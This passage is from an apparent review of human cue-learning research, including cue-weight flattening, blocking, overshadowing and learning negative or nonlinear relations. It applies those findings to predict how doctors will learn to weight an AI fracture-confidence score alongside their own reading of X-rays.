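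Edgell had earlier proposed that people use inconspicuous cues less because they misremember them more often. If people misremember a cue on 20% of trials, a 70/30 cue looks to them like a 62/38 cue, and they will use it less. This should happen even when the inconspicuous cue is the only one. A third experiment tested this with 78 students who each saw a single cue with a validity of .25. After 200 trials, utilization was .242 for a conspicuous cue and .236 for an inconspicuous one, both close to the cue's validity. This result counts against the memory explanation and supports the idea that cues compete for limited attention.

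The third experiment used a slightly stronger cue and a simpler screen, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it shows that people can learn how much one imperfect cue is worth but fall well short when two informative cues and a useless one appear together. A doctor looking at a wrist also faces a mix of informative and useless cues. The circle's resemblance to the letter O may matter for AI scores too, because "fracture, 80%" is already in the form of the judgment the doctor has to make, while a swollen wrist is not.

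### Learning speed compared with an ideal observer

Smedslund called this kind of learning slow in 1955, and later researchers have mostly agreed, but judging its speed requires a standard of comparison. Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic describe two widely used standards, Bayes' theorem and multiple regression, in *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task*. Both define an ideal observer, a hypothetical learner who extracts all the information available in the trials so far. Some of the slowness would affect even this learner, because the trials seen so far contain limited information.

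If the AI is right 85% of the time at a given score level, an ideal observer's estimate of that accuracy has a standard error of √(.85 × .15 / n) after n cases.

| Cases at this score level | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 points |
| 50 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points |
| 400 | 1.8 points |

After 20 cases, the ideal observer cannot rule out an accuracy of 75% or 95%. If another score level is right 70% of the time, an observer with 20 cases of each would tie the two levels or rank them the wrong way round about one time in six. With 100 cases of each, this would happen less than one time in a hundred. A doctor who sees three outcomes a week, spread over five score levels, needs about eight months to collect 20 cases at each level. An ideal observer could learn faster by assuming that accuracy never falls as the score rises, but a doctor who is still unsure about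 the score after a few months is not learning slowly. Laboratory tasks can be much easier. Li and Steyvers separated the scores of right and wrong answers so widely that an ideal observer could judge 97% of cases correctly.

By this standard, the group in the 1965 experiment does not seem to have been slow to learn the right order. After 40 trials with the same cues, an ideal observer's estimate of each weight would still have a standard error of about .07, which is large compared with the difference of .17 between neighbouring weights. By then, the 57 people's average weights already differed clearly. Averaging over so many people removes a lot of noise, though, so this doesn't mean that each person had learned the order.

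People take much longer than they should to find the informative cue among others. In *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity* (Wang, Christie and colleagues, 2016), 107 students refereed a game in which two computer players put tokens into three boxes. On each of 400 rounds, the student opened one box and then guessed which player had won overall. Only one box was informative, and it indicated the winner on 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of rounds, depending on the student. In the simpler version of the game, students with a 95% or 100% box quickly learned to open it. Those with a 75% or 85% box opened it only a little more often than the one-third expected by chance, and improved only slightly.

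An ideal observer who had opened each box 40 times could usually pick out even the 75% box, and students had 400 rounds. Students used the box well once they had opened it, choosing the winner it indicated about 85% of the time in both of the weaker conditions, but they did not learn which box to open. Wang and colleagues gave course credit and no money for good performance, so students lost nothing by opening the wrong box, and may have opened some boxes out of curiosity.

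*Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?* (Ong, Zhang and Liu, 2025) reports similarly little progress. Participants assigned pictures to one of two invented art periods, and only one of each picture's four features mattered. When that feature was right 75% of the time, the non-autistic adults chose the likelier period on 58% of the first 50 trials and 61% of the next 50. When it was always right, their score rose from 62% to 70%. The autistic adults did about as well. In a second task, with four labelled cues that all mattered, neither group improved significantly between the first and second halves of 128 trials.

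Noise can't be the whole reason, because people also learn slowly without it. Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2019), in *Testing learning mechanisms of rule-based judgment*, asked 51 people to judge how many small animals a cartoon creature had caught. The answer was exactly four times the size of one feature, plus three times a second, plus twice a third, plus the fourth. A perfect reasoner who knew that the rule was a weighted sum could work it out from five suitable examples. People's typical error (the root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily) fell from 9.1 in the first 25 trials to 6.2 in the last 25 of 200. If all feature values were equally common, someone who answered 25 every time would have an error of about 9.4, so even near the end of 200 trials with exact feedback, people's error was only about a third lower than that.

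Hoffmann and colleagues then changed the rule without announcing it, so that only the two previously weakest features counted, with weights of 4 and 6. Error jumped to 10.6 and fell to 7.4 over the next 200 trials. Because the new rule produced more widely spread answers, a constant guess would now have an error of about 12.3. Relative to that baseline, people ended up doing better on the second rule than on the first, though the second rule was also simpler. Some individuals never adapted. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite two experiments in which, as with the nurses, relearning was slower than the first learning. If the meaning of an AI score changes, some users will therefore probably fail to adapt, even if the average user does.

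Even more practice than these experiments provided may not be enough for people to learn to weight an unfamiliar cue well. In *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, people learned a new sensory cue and then combined it with sight. Combining the two improved their precision less than ideal weighting would have, although people often combine highly familiar cues almost ideally. The paper notes that nobody knows how fast people learn the reliability of a new cue, and that 1,200 trials were not always enough in related work.

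### Evidence that people weight cues well

Several experiments found no flattening. Summers (1962), as summarized by Holzworth, gave ninth-grade students three cues of different validities and found that they used each cue in proportion to its validity throughout the session. Proportional use preserves the ratios between the validities, so this result contradicts the flattening in the 1965 experiment. Dudycha and Naylor (1966) tested 60 people on pairs of uncorrelated cues, with validities between .20 and .80, and found that they matched their weights well to those of the task. The predictions in Birnbaum's experiment also fitted an average in which a cue's weight depended on its validity.

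Naylor and Clark (1968) seem to have found overuse. Ninety students learned to predict a number from a single cue over 200 trials, with a different validity for each group of ten. When the relation was positive, utilization exceeded validity, and the excess was greatest for the weakest cues. This is less of an error than it seems, because with one cue and a linear rule, utilization is the same as consistency, and a perfect judge would have a utilization of 1 for any cue with some validity. The mistake is in the size of the predictions. Brehmer and Lindberg (1970) found that 54 students used cues with validities of .45, .70 and .90 equally consistently, but made more extreme predictions from the weaker ones, when they should have stayed closer to the average.

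If people who respond as strongly to a weak cue as to a strong one do the same when both appear together, their weights will be flattened. Naylor and Clark's result would then fit flattening better than it first seems to. But the habit may be specific to numerical tasks. Björkman (1969) found that when the cue and the outcome each had two possible values, people used strong cues more than their validity warranted and weak cues less, which would exaggerate the differences between cues.

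More recent studies give the most favorable evidence about human learners. In three experiments with four cues, Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006, *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*) found that people learned the task and accurately answered direct questions about the cues and their own judgments. The researchers estimated each person's weights over a moving window of trials to track how the weights changed. Patterns that earlier researchers had taken for poor strategies, such as relying on only one cue, could arise while a person was gradually learning the statistics of all the cues. Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010, *Learning in a changing environment*) found that people responded to both sudden and gradual changes in what the cues meant, and again had good insight into what they had learned.

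These findings limit the pessimistic reading of the field, but they don't rule out flattening. A person can know which cue is best, say so when asked, perform well above chance and still give the best cue only twice the weight of the worst when it deserves three times as much. This error barely lowers achievement. Experiments that report ratios test flattening most directly, and among these the results of Summers and the 1965 experiment conflict.

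### Why weights might flatten

Caution may explain why people weight cues too equally. Learners who have seen few trials should not trust such a small sample, and should stay near their initial assumptions. This flattens their weights only if they first assumed the cues were about equally useful. For example, a learner who starts with three equal weights and moves halfway toward .50, .33 and .17 will have .42, .33 and .25. If the learner instead assumes at first that all the cues are worthless and moves cautiously away from zero, the weights will be too small but in the right ratio.

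There is some evidence that people start with equal weights. Schenck (1969) found that people's weights were virtually perfect when the two cues were equally valid, and Uhl's students did slightly better with equal weights than with slightly unequal ones. Dracup, in a thesis on classifying cases from two cues, found that a rule with equal weights described the decisions of people who had learned to use the cues with any validity. But uncertainty about the weights does not always justify caution. By the end of the 1965 experiment, an ideal observer would have known each weight to within about .03, yet people's weight for the best cue was .09 too low. The cartoon task had no noise, so people had no such reason to be cautious.

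Noisy feedback may still do harm by spreading people's attention across more cues. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Little and Lewandowsky gave some people feedback that was always right and others feedback that was right 75% of the time. People with the unreliable feedback used the informative features less and remembered the irrelevant ones better, apparently because being wrong led them to look at more features. Spreading attention this way moves weight from strong cues to weak ones, as flattening requires.

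Limited attention, on the other hand, need not make the weights more equal. The learning model that best described two thirds of Hoffmann and colleagues' participants limits the sum of the weights a person can hold. When the sum exceeds the limit, the model subtracts the same amount from each weight. With a limit of 1, weights of .5, .5, .25 and .25 become .375, .375, .125 and .125, so the strong cues go from twice the weight of the weak ones to three times. If one weight is large enough, the others fall to zero. When Hoffmann and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment, it gave the best cue slightly more weight than people did and the worst cue less. People's weights were therefore more equal than the model's, so a limit of this kind can't explain why people weight cues too equally.

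Noisy responding explains even less, since it usually doesn't change the ratios between cue weights. It can change them when the response scale has ends. An estimate of 95% can err much further down than up, so errors pull extreme judgments inward more than moderate ones, and a strong cue produces more of the extreme judgments. This might matter for doctors who answer in percentages, but it is more a flaw in the measurement than in what they have learned.

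The most persuasive explanation for why flattening lasts is that it reduces achievement so little. In the 1965 experiment, the average weights people used would have achieved about .82 if applied consistently, against .83 for the best weights, a difference nobody could notice in 200 trials by watching their own success. Peterson and Pitz (1985), in *Explicit cue weighting in a prediction task*, found that most people did try to learn in roughly this way, by testing guesses about the cues' relative importance more or less at random. The right weights were among those they tried, but they failed because they didn't keep any guess for enough trials to find out whether it was good. A person who switches among guesses like this will also have flat weights on average over the session.

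Better feedback might not help such a person much. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* reports no improvement in learning from a form of training that rewarded whichever choice the total evidence favoured, which removed chance from the feedback. Even without noise, an outcome doesn't show which of several cues was responsible for it.

The most likely explanation therefore combines three factors: people start near equal weights, noisy outcomes keep their attention spread across the cues, and the remaining error lowers their accuracy too little to give them a reason to correct it. If this is right, flattening should shrink when the cues differ greatly in validity, because equal weights then reduce accuracy more. Uhl's students did much better with very unequal weights, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

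### The prediction for an AI score

If doctors flatten cue weights, they will underuse an informative AI score when weaker cues are also present. A doctor will probably know that the score is the best cue available but still give it too little weight compared with the faint line and the swelling. If the 1965 ratio carries over, a score that deserves three times the weight of another cue will get about twice. The contrary results justify only moderate confidence in this prediction. It describes doctors on average, and some will weight the cues correctly or even exaggerate the differences between them.

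The prediction should fail when the score is the only informative cue on the screen, since Edgell and colleagues' students used a lone cue about as much as its validity warranted. It should also fail when the score is almost never misleading, because students with a 95% or 100% box found it quickly. A large coloured number beside a faint grey image could draw more of the doctor's attention than its validity warrants, which could cancel or reverse the flattening. The prediction should also fail for a doctor who starts with a firm belief for or against the AI instead of assuming that all cues are roughly equal.

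When the AI is less accurate than the person using it, flattening predicts *overuse*. An experienced radiologist's own impression is more valid than a mediocre system's score, so moving the two weights closer together gives the score too much weight. Training all of a hospital's staff to trust the score more would therefore help the novices but make the best radiologists less accurate.

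## Experiments on competition between cues

Edgell and colleagues' single-cue and three-cue experiments suggested that how much people learn about one cue can depend on which other cues they see with it. Theories of learning from error explain part of this. They also imply that how much weight a doctor gives the faint line and the AI score may depend on which one they learn to use first.

### Learning from a shared error

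The best-known of these theories is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972 to explain how animals learn. It is a version of a rule that Widrow and Hoff had proposed about a decade earlier for simple artificial networks, as Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, recount. On each trial, the learner adds up the weights of all the cues present, which gives a prediction. The learner then compares this prediction with the outcome and corrects the weight of every cue present by a fraction of the error:

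change in a cue's weight = learning rate × (outcome − sum of the weights of all cues present)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because all the cues share one prediction error, a cue gains weight only to the extent that the cues together failed to predict the outcome.

Suppose the learning rate is .2 and every wrist in a series is broken, with both a faint line and a high AI score each time. An experienced doctor has already seen about ten cases without the score, so the line starts with a weight of about .9 and the score with a weight of 0. The prediction on the first case is .9 and the error is .1, so each cue gains .2 × .1, or .02. On the next case the error is .06 and each cue gains .012. The gains keep shrinking, and the score ends at .05. A new doctor, who starts with both weights at 0, has an error of 1 on the first case, and both cues end at .5.

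| Cases with both cues | Experienced doctor: line | Experienced doctor: AI score | New doctor: line | New doctor: AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .90 | .00 | .00 | .00 |
| 1 | .92 | .02 | .20 | .20 |
| 2 | .93 | .03 | .32 | .32 |
| 3 | .94 | .04 | .39 | .39 |
| In the end | .95 | .05 | .50 | .50 |

Both doctors end up predicting perfectly when they have both cues. But if they see only the score, the new doctor predicts .5 and the experienced doctor predicts .05. The experienced doctor shows *blocking*, the failure to learn about a new cue because an established cue already predicts the outcome. The new doctor shows *overshadowing*, in which cues learned together each gain less weight than they would have gained alone, which here would have been 1. The two weights can differ if one cue is more conspicuous. For example, if the score has a learning rate of .3 and the line has a rate of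 .1, the score's weight ends at .75 and the line's at .25.

Blocking is permanent in this example only because the line is never wrong. When an established cue sometimes fails, errors continue, and the new cue can gain weight from them. Gluck and Bower (1988) point out in *From Conditioning to Category Learning* that with enough trials the rule settles on regression weights. These are the best weights in the lens model, and they already allow for redundancy. Earlier training then delays learning about a new cue but doesn't prevent it.

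The delay can be calculated for the earlier case, in which the score has a validity of .7, the impression has a validity of .5, and the two correlate at .4. The score's best weight is .60. When cues vary in degree, the rule also multiplies each correction by the cue's value. With a learning rate of .05, a doctor who starts with no weight on either cue takes 35 cases, on average, to give the score a weight of .50. A doctor who starts with a weight of .50 on the impression, equal to its validity, takes 51 cases.

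### Blocking and overshadowing in people

Kamin discovered blocking in the 1960s by teaching animals that a light predicted a shock, then presenting the light and a tone together before the shock. The animals learned almost nothing about the tone. De Houwer and Beckers report in *A review of recent developments in research and theories* that Dickinson, Shanks and Evenden found the same effect in people in 1984. People judged a cue to be less closely related to an outcome if they had first seen another cue predict that outcome on its own. Models that only compared how often the outcome occurred with and without the cue could not explain this.

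Gluck and Bower tested the rule on a task with imperfect cues. Nineteen people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, each with one to four symptoms, and were told the right answer each time. A quarter of the patients had a rare disease and the rest had a common one. Exactly half of the patients with one particular symptom had the rare disease, but after training, people estimated the share at 67% on average.

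The rule predicts an error in this direction. Patients with the common disease who had this symptom usually had other symptoms too, so the rule assigns much of the weight for the common disease to those other symptoms. Patients with the rare disease were less likely to have the other symptoms, so the rule assigns this symptom more of the weight for the rare disease.

The 67% has another possible explanation. Of the patients with only this symptom, 67% had the rare disease, and people diagnosed 66% with it. Some people may have been thinking of these patients, although the question was about all patients with the symptom. Gluck and Bower's third experiment counts against this explanation, because every patient had four symptoms and the results again supported the rule.

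People's diagnoses were much more accurate than their estimates for single symptoms. Across the 15 possible combinations of symptoms, the rate at which they chose the rare disease differed from its true rate by an average of only three percentage points. A doctor might similarly use an AI score well but misjudge how often it is right when asked, so a hospital that surveyed its doctors' opinions of the score could easily misunderstand how they use it.

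Overshadowing also occurs in simpler tasks. Eimas (1969), whose work Holzworth summarizes, trained 270 children on two, three or four cues that each gave the right answer. Most children learned something about at least two cues, but the more cues there were, the less they learned about each one.

Kruschke and Johansen (1998), in *An Attentionally-Based Connectionist Model of Overshadowing and Cue-Competition in Human Learning*, kept one cue's validity constant and presented it either alone or with a second cue of zero, equal or greater validity. The more valid the second cue was, the less people used the first. This is a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner rule if the cues are uncorrelated, as they usually are in such experiments. Each cue's best weight is then its own validity, regardless of the other cue's, and the rule should eventually reach it. Busemeyer, Myung and McDaniel proved in 1993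 that a class of network models cannot produce this kind of competition once training is complete.

### Irrelevant cues

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an irrelevant cue should also cause no lasting drop in performance, because its weight stays near zero. But in a 1973 experiment that Holzworth summarizes, Castellan found that irrelevant cues lowered performance, most of all when the relevant cue was moderately valid. The experiment gave 595 undergraduates 400 trials with one relevant cue and varying numbers of irrelevant ones. The drop shrank with practice but did not disappear.

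Edgell (1996), in *Irrelevant Information in Probabilistic Categorization*, reported six more experiments, in which an irrelevant cue reduced people's use of information in combinations of other cues. In Tsao (1994), people learned three cues with weights of .67, .33 and 0 but tended to weight them equally, especially under time pressure. A screen that surrounds a moderately accurate AI score with uninformative readings could therefore reduce doctors' use of the score, especially when they are in a hurry.

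### Redundant cues

The effect of redundancy is harder to isolate, because changing the correlation between two cues usually changes something else about the task. Naylor and Schenck (1968) gave nine groups of ten students 200 trials with two cues. The correlation between the cues was 0, .4 or .8, and the task's predictability (Re) was .5, .7 or .9. Achievement was higher when the cues were more redundant, particularly in predictable tasks. But if two cues have the same validity r, and r12 is the correlation between them, then:

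Re² = 2r² / (1 + r12)

If Re stays at .9 while the correlation between the cues rises from 0 to .8, each cue's validity must rise from .64 to .85. Students with redundant cues could then do well by following either one, so higher achievement would not show that redundancy itself helps.

Later results were mixed. Lindell and Stewart (1974) tested 80 undergraduates with correlations between cues from −.8 to .8 and found that performance was better when redundancy was *lower*. Schmitt (1973) varied the correlation while keeping both validities and predictability the same. With validities of .8 and .6, correlations of .12 and .95 both give an Re² of .9. People with the highly correlated cues were more consistent but achieved less, and they could not match the best weights. These weights are about .74 and .51 at the lower correlation, but 2.4 and −1.6 at the higher one, so people would have had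 to give the second cue a negative weight even though it correlated positively with the criterion.

A more common mistake is to ignore redundancy. Armelius and Armelius (1974) trained 64 undergraduates on cues with intercorrelations of 0, .4 and .8. The students tended to weight each cue by its separate validity instead of using the best weights, so they had learned how each cue related to the criterion but not how to allow for the overlap between cues. A doctor who weighted cues this way would count shared evidence twice.

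This is the opposite of blocking, in which people give the second cue too little credit. Predictability may partly determine which error people make. In another 1974 study, Brehmer found that people learned the best weights for correlated cues when the task was highly predictable, but found no evidence that they did when it was less so. Order may matter too, because blocking requires one cue to come first.

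A cue that contains no new information can still help if it saves people work. Sniezek and Reeves (1986) asked 64 undergraduates to predict a number from a single cue over 150 trials. On some trials, they also showed the average past outcome for that value of the cue. Anyone with a perfect memory could have calculated this average, but displaying it greatly improved accuracy. The students used it as a starting point rather than simply copying it. A well-calibrated AI score similarly summarizes how often such answers have been right, so it could help a doctor who has seen all the underlying evidence but combines it unreliably.

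### Competition for attention

Kruschke and Johansen (1999), in *A model of probabilistic category learning*, explained many of these findings with RASHNL, a model in which cues compete for attention. RASHNL stores past cases and predicts the outcome of a new case from those most similar to it. The more attention a cue gets, the more it affects similarity. After an error, the model rapidly shifts attention toward cues that would have reduced the error and away from those that would have increased it. It also learns to make the same shifts in future. Total attention is limited, so a strong or conspicuous cue takes attention from a weaker one, and an irrelevant cue can take some from a useful one.

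The model's learning rates also fall with practice. This makes sense when most remaining errors are due to chance, but it means the model learns less from information that arrives late. Edgell and Morrissey (1987) found the same effect in people. In some of their experiments, one cue was informative throughout training and another became informative only partway through. People used the late cue less than they would have if it had been informative from the start, and the longer the delay, the less they used it.

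Attention may also explain why blocking has lasting effects. In four disease-diagnosis experiments in Kruschke and Blair's *Blocking and backward blocking involve learned inattention*, people learned less about a cue after it had been blocked. Doctors who have learned to overlook an AI score might therefore be slow to notice when an update makes the score more useful.

Edgell's experiments are the main evidence against the model's account of salience. If attention is limited, a conspicuous irrelevant cue should reduce people's use of a valid cue more than an inconspicuous one. According to Edgell and colleagues, the 1996 study found only a slight, nonsignificant difference, and a replication found a slight difference in the opposite direction. These results fit the earlier memory explanation, because people who misremember a useless cue will still see no relation between it and the outcome.

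Kruschke and Johansen replied that the 1996 study was too small to detect the effect, and they found it when they used words as cues. Edgell and colleagues were not convinced, because the words appeared in random order on the screen and people may not have realized that they came from two fixed pairs, each making up one cue. Kruschke and Johansen had also had difficulty finding materials that produced the effect.

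Other evidence supports the idea that cues compete for attention. In Kruschke and Johansen's 1998 report, salience had only a small effect on people's use of a cue shown alone but a large effect when an irrelevant cue appeared beside it. The later single-cue experiment by Edgell and colleagues is consistent with this. But a model with one fixed salience value per cue cannot reproduce Edgell and colleagues' three-cue results, in which salience varied with the task. Attention is probably limited, but it would be unwise to predict a confidence score's influence from its size and colour alone.

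### When people reason about causes

Several findings suggest that people also reason about whether a new cue matters. Shanks (1985) reversed the usual order by first showing two cues together with the outcome, then one of them alone with the outcome. People then lowered their judgment of the absent cue. The original Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this effect, called *backward blocking*, because it changes only the weights of cues that are present. But the inference is reasonable, because if one cue is enough to produce the outcome, the other may have contributed nothing.

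De Houwer and Beckers describe an experiment in which a screen hid the place where the second cue could appear during the first stage. Afterwards, the experimenter told half the participants that this cue had been absent and the other half that it had been present. Only people who believed the cue had been absent showed blocking. Both groups had seen the same events, so the difference must have come from how they later interpreted those events.

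Blocking is also weaker when the first cue already produces the greatest possible outcome. In one experiment, the outcome was an explosion with an intensity of 10. When the scale ended at 20, people could see that the second cue added nothing. When it ended at 10, they could not tell, and blocking was weaker. De Houwer and Beckers caution that researchers had yet to test whether the same holds for an outcome's probability. If it does, a doctor whose own reading has always been right should be uncertain about the score's value rather than conclude that it is useless.

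Waldmann found blocking more often when people thought of the cues as possible causes of the outcome than when they thought of them as its effects. If one cause fully explains an outcome, a second may be unnecessary, but one disease can have two symptoms. A fracture causes the faint line and, through the image, the AI's score. A doctor who thinks of both as effects of the fracture would have no reason to dismiss the score just because the line already predicts fractures. But a doctor who knows that the AI saw only the same image might still regard its score as repeating the same evidence.

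Supporters of error-driven learning revised the rule in reply. Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994) let a cue lose weight when it is expected but absent, which produces backward blocking. Dickinson and Burke (1996) then found that backward blocking occurred only if the two cues had consistently appeared together, whereas ordinary blocking did not require this. The revised models predict that difference, unlike a theory in which people just compare probabilities.

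The revised models also fail to explain some results. In De Houwer and Beckers's experiments, information about one cue changed people's judgments of another cue, even though they had no reason to expect that other cue on that trial. Order effects are also inconsistent, since recent trials count more in some studies and early trials count more in others. Neither account explains all the results. People probably learn from error but also use their beliefs about the cues, so blocking should depend partly on what users think an AI system does. Liu and Luhmann's *Blocking Requires Uncertainty about Novel Cues* (2011) adds that blocking occurs only when people are unsure about the new cue.

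### Predictions for experts and novices

If the competition found in these experiments extends to AI scores, experts with well-established cues may learn little about a newly added score, even an informative one. In the earlier calculation, the delay was modest, with the expert needing 51 cases instead of 35, but that assumed both doctors learned at the same rate. If long experience has lowered the expert's rate from .05 to .01, the expert needs about 255 cases to give the score the same weight. At three known outcomes a week, that would take more than a year and a half.

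Dudycha and Naylor's 1966 experiment suggests that adding a cue may make people's judgments worse. A second cue always helped when the first had a validity of .40 and always hurt when the first had a validity of .80. Experts might therefore do worse for a while after a hospital introduces a useful confidence score.

Novices who begin with a score may have the opposite problem and learn little about the case itself. Suppose a trainee has learned to give the score a weight of .70 before starting to learn from the image, whose best weight is .26. With a learning rate of .05, the trainee needs 39 cases on average to give the image a weight of .20, compared with 13 for someone who starts with no weight on either cue. Even a trainee who meets both cues together may learn more about the score, because recognizing a faint fracture takes more practice than reading a number. The trainee's decisions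 could look good, and the gap in knowledge would become obvious only when the system was unavailable or gave a misleading score.

Disagreements between the two cues should reduce both problems. People pay extra attention to a new cue if it appears when a familiar cue's usual outcome fails to occur, an effect psychologists call *highlighting*. An expert should therefore learn more about the score from a case where it was right and their own reading was wrong than from many cases where both were right. Trainees should likewise learn more about the image from cases where it correctly contradicts the score.

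Collins, Percy and colleagues (2011), in *Integrating Advice and Experience*, came close to testing the prediction for experts, but used human advisers instead of an AI. In their first study, 45 students chose between two stocks on the recommendations of named advisers. The students first learned that one adviser was always right, and then a second, equally accurate adviser joined the first. For comparison, two other advisers who were also always right appeared together from the start. The students showed blocking, meaning that they learned less about the adviser who had joined a proven one. They also showed highlighting.

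But blocking disappeared in later studies in which advice appeared alongside other kinds of cues. Collins and colleagues concluded that people don't treat agreement between different kinds of sources as redundant, and may find it particularly convincing. If doctors think of an AI score as advice and the X-ray as direct evidence, blocking may not occur, and they would then risk counting the same evidence twice.

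An AI version of the experiment would need one group that practised without the score and another that had it from the beginning. Bass and Pritchett's participants all judged air traffic alone before the automated judge appeared, so their study lacked the second group. Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to people's use of AI scores, but their task had no other useful cue to compete with the score. The evidence for both predictions therefore comes from experiments with symptoms, shapes and human advisers. It is stronger for a delay in learning than for a permanent failure to learn.

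## Experiments on negative and nonlinear relations

Blocking and overshadowing affect how much weight a cue gets, but people also have to learn the form of the cue's relation to the outcome. In a *negative* relation, higher values of the cue go with lower values of the outcome. In a *nonlinear* relation, the outcome may rise over part of the cue's range, then level off or fall. The relation between an AI's confidence score and its accuracy can take either form. For example, answers marked 98% might be wrong more often than answers marked 90%. A doctor would have to discover this from experience, and people find some forms much easier to discover than others.

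### Negative relations

Björkman (1965), whose experiment Holzworth summarizes, taught twelve-year-olds to respond to one line with another of the right length. Longer lines required longer responses in one group and shorter responses in the other. The first group learned better and also did better on line lengths not used in training.

Naylor and Clark's nine groups learned correlations from −.80 to +.80. The groups with weak positive cues overused them, but those with negative cues consistently underused them. Naylor and Clark attributed this to a general tendency to assume that related things rise together. A student whose cue had a validity of −.80 could have reached an achievement of .80, but would have achieved less than .64 (.80 × .80) if their utilization was weaker than the validity.

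Two negative cues are even harder to learn. Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, had 80 students predict a number from two others over 150 trials. The cues had validities of .60 and .20 for half the students and −.60 and −.20 for the rest. All the numbers averaged 50, so subtracting each cue from 100 would have turned the negative task into the equivalent positive one. Students with negative cues nevertheless learned little or nothing.

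However, Brehmer (1973), also in Holzworth's bibliography, found that high school students learned positive relations faster than negative ones, but that their final performance depended only on the correlation between the cue and the criterion. This suggests that people can eventually learn a negative relation as well as a positive one when there is only one cue. Eisler and Spolander (1970) found roughly equal performance on rising and falling lines, but had only seven children in each group.

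Slovic (1974) investigated why negative relations are hard to learn in two experiments with 137 students. In the first, the similarity between the cue and the criterion mattered most. In the second, negative relations became much easier to learn when Slovic removed the middle values of the cue. A middle value of the cue goes with a middle value of the criterion whether the relation is positive or negative, so students could not learn the direction of the relation from those trials.

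The same problem could arise with an AI score. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a score is calibrated or reversed. If it is reversed, answers marked 98% are right 60% of the time and answers marked 80% are right 78% of the time. An answer marked 98% is then 20 times as likely to be wrong if the score is reversed as if it is calibrated (.40 against .02), but an answer marked 80% is only 1.1 times as likely to be wrong (.22 against .20). So a doctor who mostly sees scores near 80% would get almost no evidence about the score's direction.

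### Testing rules in a fixed order

Brehmer (1974) proposed that people bring a set of possible rules to the task and test them in order, starting with the one that comes to mind most readily. According to Holzworth's summary, Brehmer ran five experiments with 140 students. In the first three, students thought of a positive line most readily, then a negative line, then curves. In the fourth, the speed at which they learned each relation followed the same order. In the fifth, students reported the rules they were trying, and they tried them in the predicted order.

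If people expect the right rule to fit every case, noise will make them reject correct rules as well as wrong ones. If a doctor abandons any rule that fails twice in a row, a rule that fails on a fraction q of cases will last (1 + q)/q² cases on average.

| How often the rule is right | Average number of cases before two failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 95% | 420 |
| 80% | 30 |
| 60% | 9 |
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 6 |

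A rule that is right 60% of the time lasts hardly longer than a useless one. A doctor who starts with the correct rule, that higher scores are safer, could therefore drop it for a worse one. This is consistent with Peterson and Pitz's finding that people gave up their guesses about cue weights too soon.

Brehmer's later experiments give the idea some indirect support. In a 1976 experiment, 18 students testing rules they had been given used the same amount of information whether the cue was strong or weak, even though a weak cue calls for more because each case is less informative. In four experiments with 132 students, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978) found that students who knew the task was probabilistic did not adopt statistical strategies, and that telling students to use such strategies did not improve their performance. In an earlier experiment, students who knew how much error to expect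 from the best strategy did worse than those who did not know this.

None of these experiments directly shows people dropping a correct rule because of noise. In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues also object that Brehmer never specified exactly how people reject a rule, so the two-failure rule above is only one possibility. Noise also does not always hurt performance. Norman (1977) asked 60 students to name the two relevant cues after every trial and found that making the criterion less predictable had little effect on how well they did, at least within the range tested.

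### Curved relations that people did learn

People can learn nonlinear relations even though they prefer linear ones. Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 30 people two cues, one related linearly to the criterion and the other nonlinearly. Each cue partly predicted the criterion, and together they predicted it perfectly. According to Holzworth's summary, people improved in both overall accuracy and their use of the nonlinear cue.

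Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969) gave 64 students much more practice, with 640 trials of estimating the age of simulated blood cells from two visible features. The relation between the features and age was linear, multiplicative or exponential, depending on the group. Students tended to begin with a linear rule, but most groups' judgments eventually matched the relation they had been shown more closely than the alternatives. De Klerk and Oppe (1972) found a similar sequence with a single cue. People learning a curved relation improved the linear part of their answers first, then the curved part.

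Some of these results are hard to reconcile with Brehmer's fixed list of rules. In 1975, Brehmer found that students could learn a J-shaped relation, which was not on the list. Brehmer suggested that either the list was longer than earlier studies had shown or people could construct new rules. A 1977 experiment supported the second explanation, but students still learned positive J-shaped rules better than negative ones, which suggested that they constructed rules from elements already in memory rather than from the data alone.

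People may also know a curved rule but struggle to apply it. Brehmer (1971) gave people rules for assigning numbers to lines. They applied the positive linear rule best, then the negative linear rule, and the two U-shaped rules worst. In a 1973 experiment with 48 pairs of students, people gave nonlinear cues less weight than linear ones, and even less when they used both kinds together. In lens-model terms, a nonlinear cue can lower both matching and consistency. A doctor who has learned that an AI's highest scores are unreliable may still fail to adjust for this on a busy day, particularly when simpler cues like swelling are available.

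### Telling people the rule, or only its direction

A description of the rule can replace much of this learning. Summers and Hammond (1966) gave 90 people different amounts of information about tasks that combined linear and nonlinear cues, and the information affected both their accuracy and how much they relied on each cue. Steinmann (1976) gave 24 students statistical information about three tasks. They performed very well even on the hardest, which combined a negative linear relation, a U-shaped relation and an inverted U. Holzworth notes that Steinmann had not expected this.

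Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978) returned to the case of two negative cues, which students in the 1975 experiments had failed to learn. They gave 60 students increasingly detailed explanations of the cues and of negative lines in general. The explanations greatly improved achievement, and students with thorough instructions could use a negative rule immediately. The earlier students could evidently have used such a rule but had not found it.

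People can also learn the rule from a partner who knows it. Andersson and Brehmer (1978) found that students learned a nonlinear task much better from someone who already knew it than from outcomes alone. For a linear task, a teacher made very little difference. A hospital that wants colleagues to teach each other about an AI score should therefore expect the most benefit where the score is nonlinearly related to outcomes.

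Lindberg and Brehmer (1977) gave some students the full distribution of outcomes for each combination of cues and let them choose which cases to see. These students used the best rules, but even with this information they did not apply them with complete consistency.

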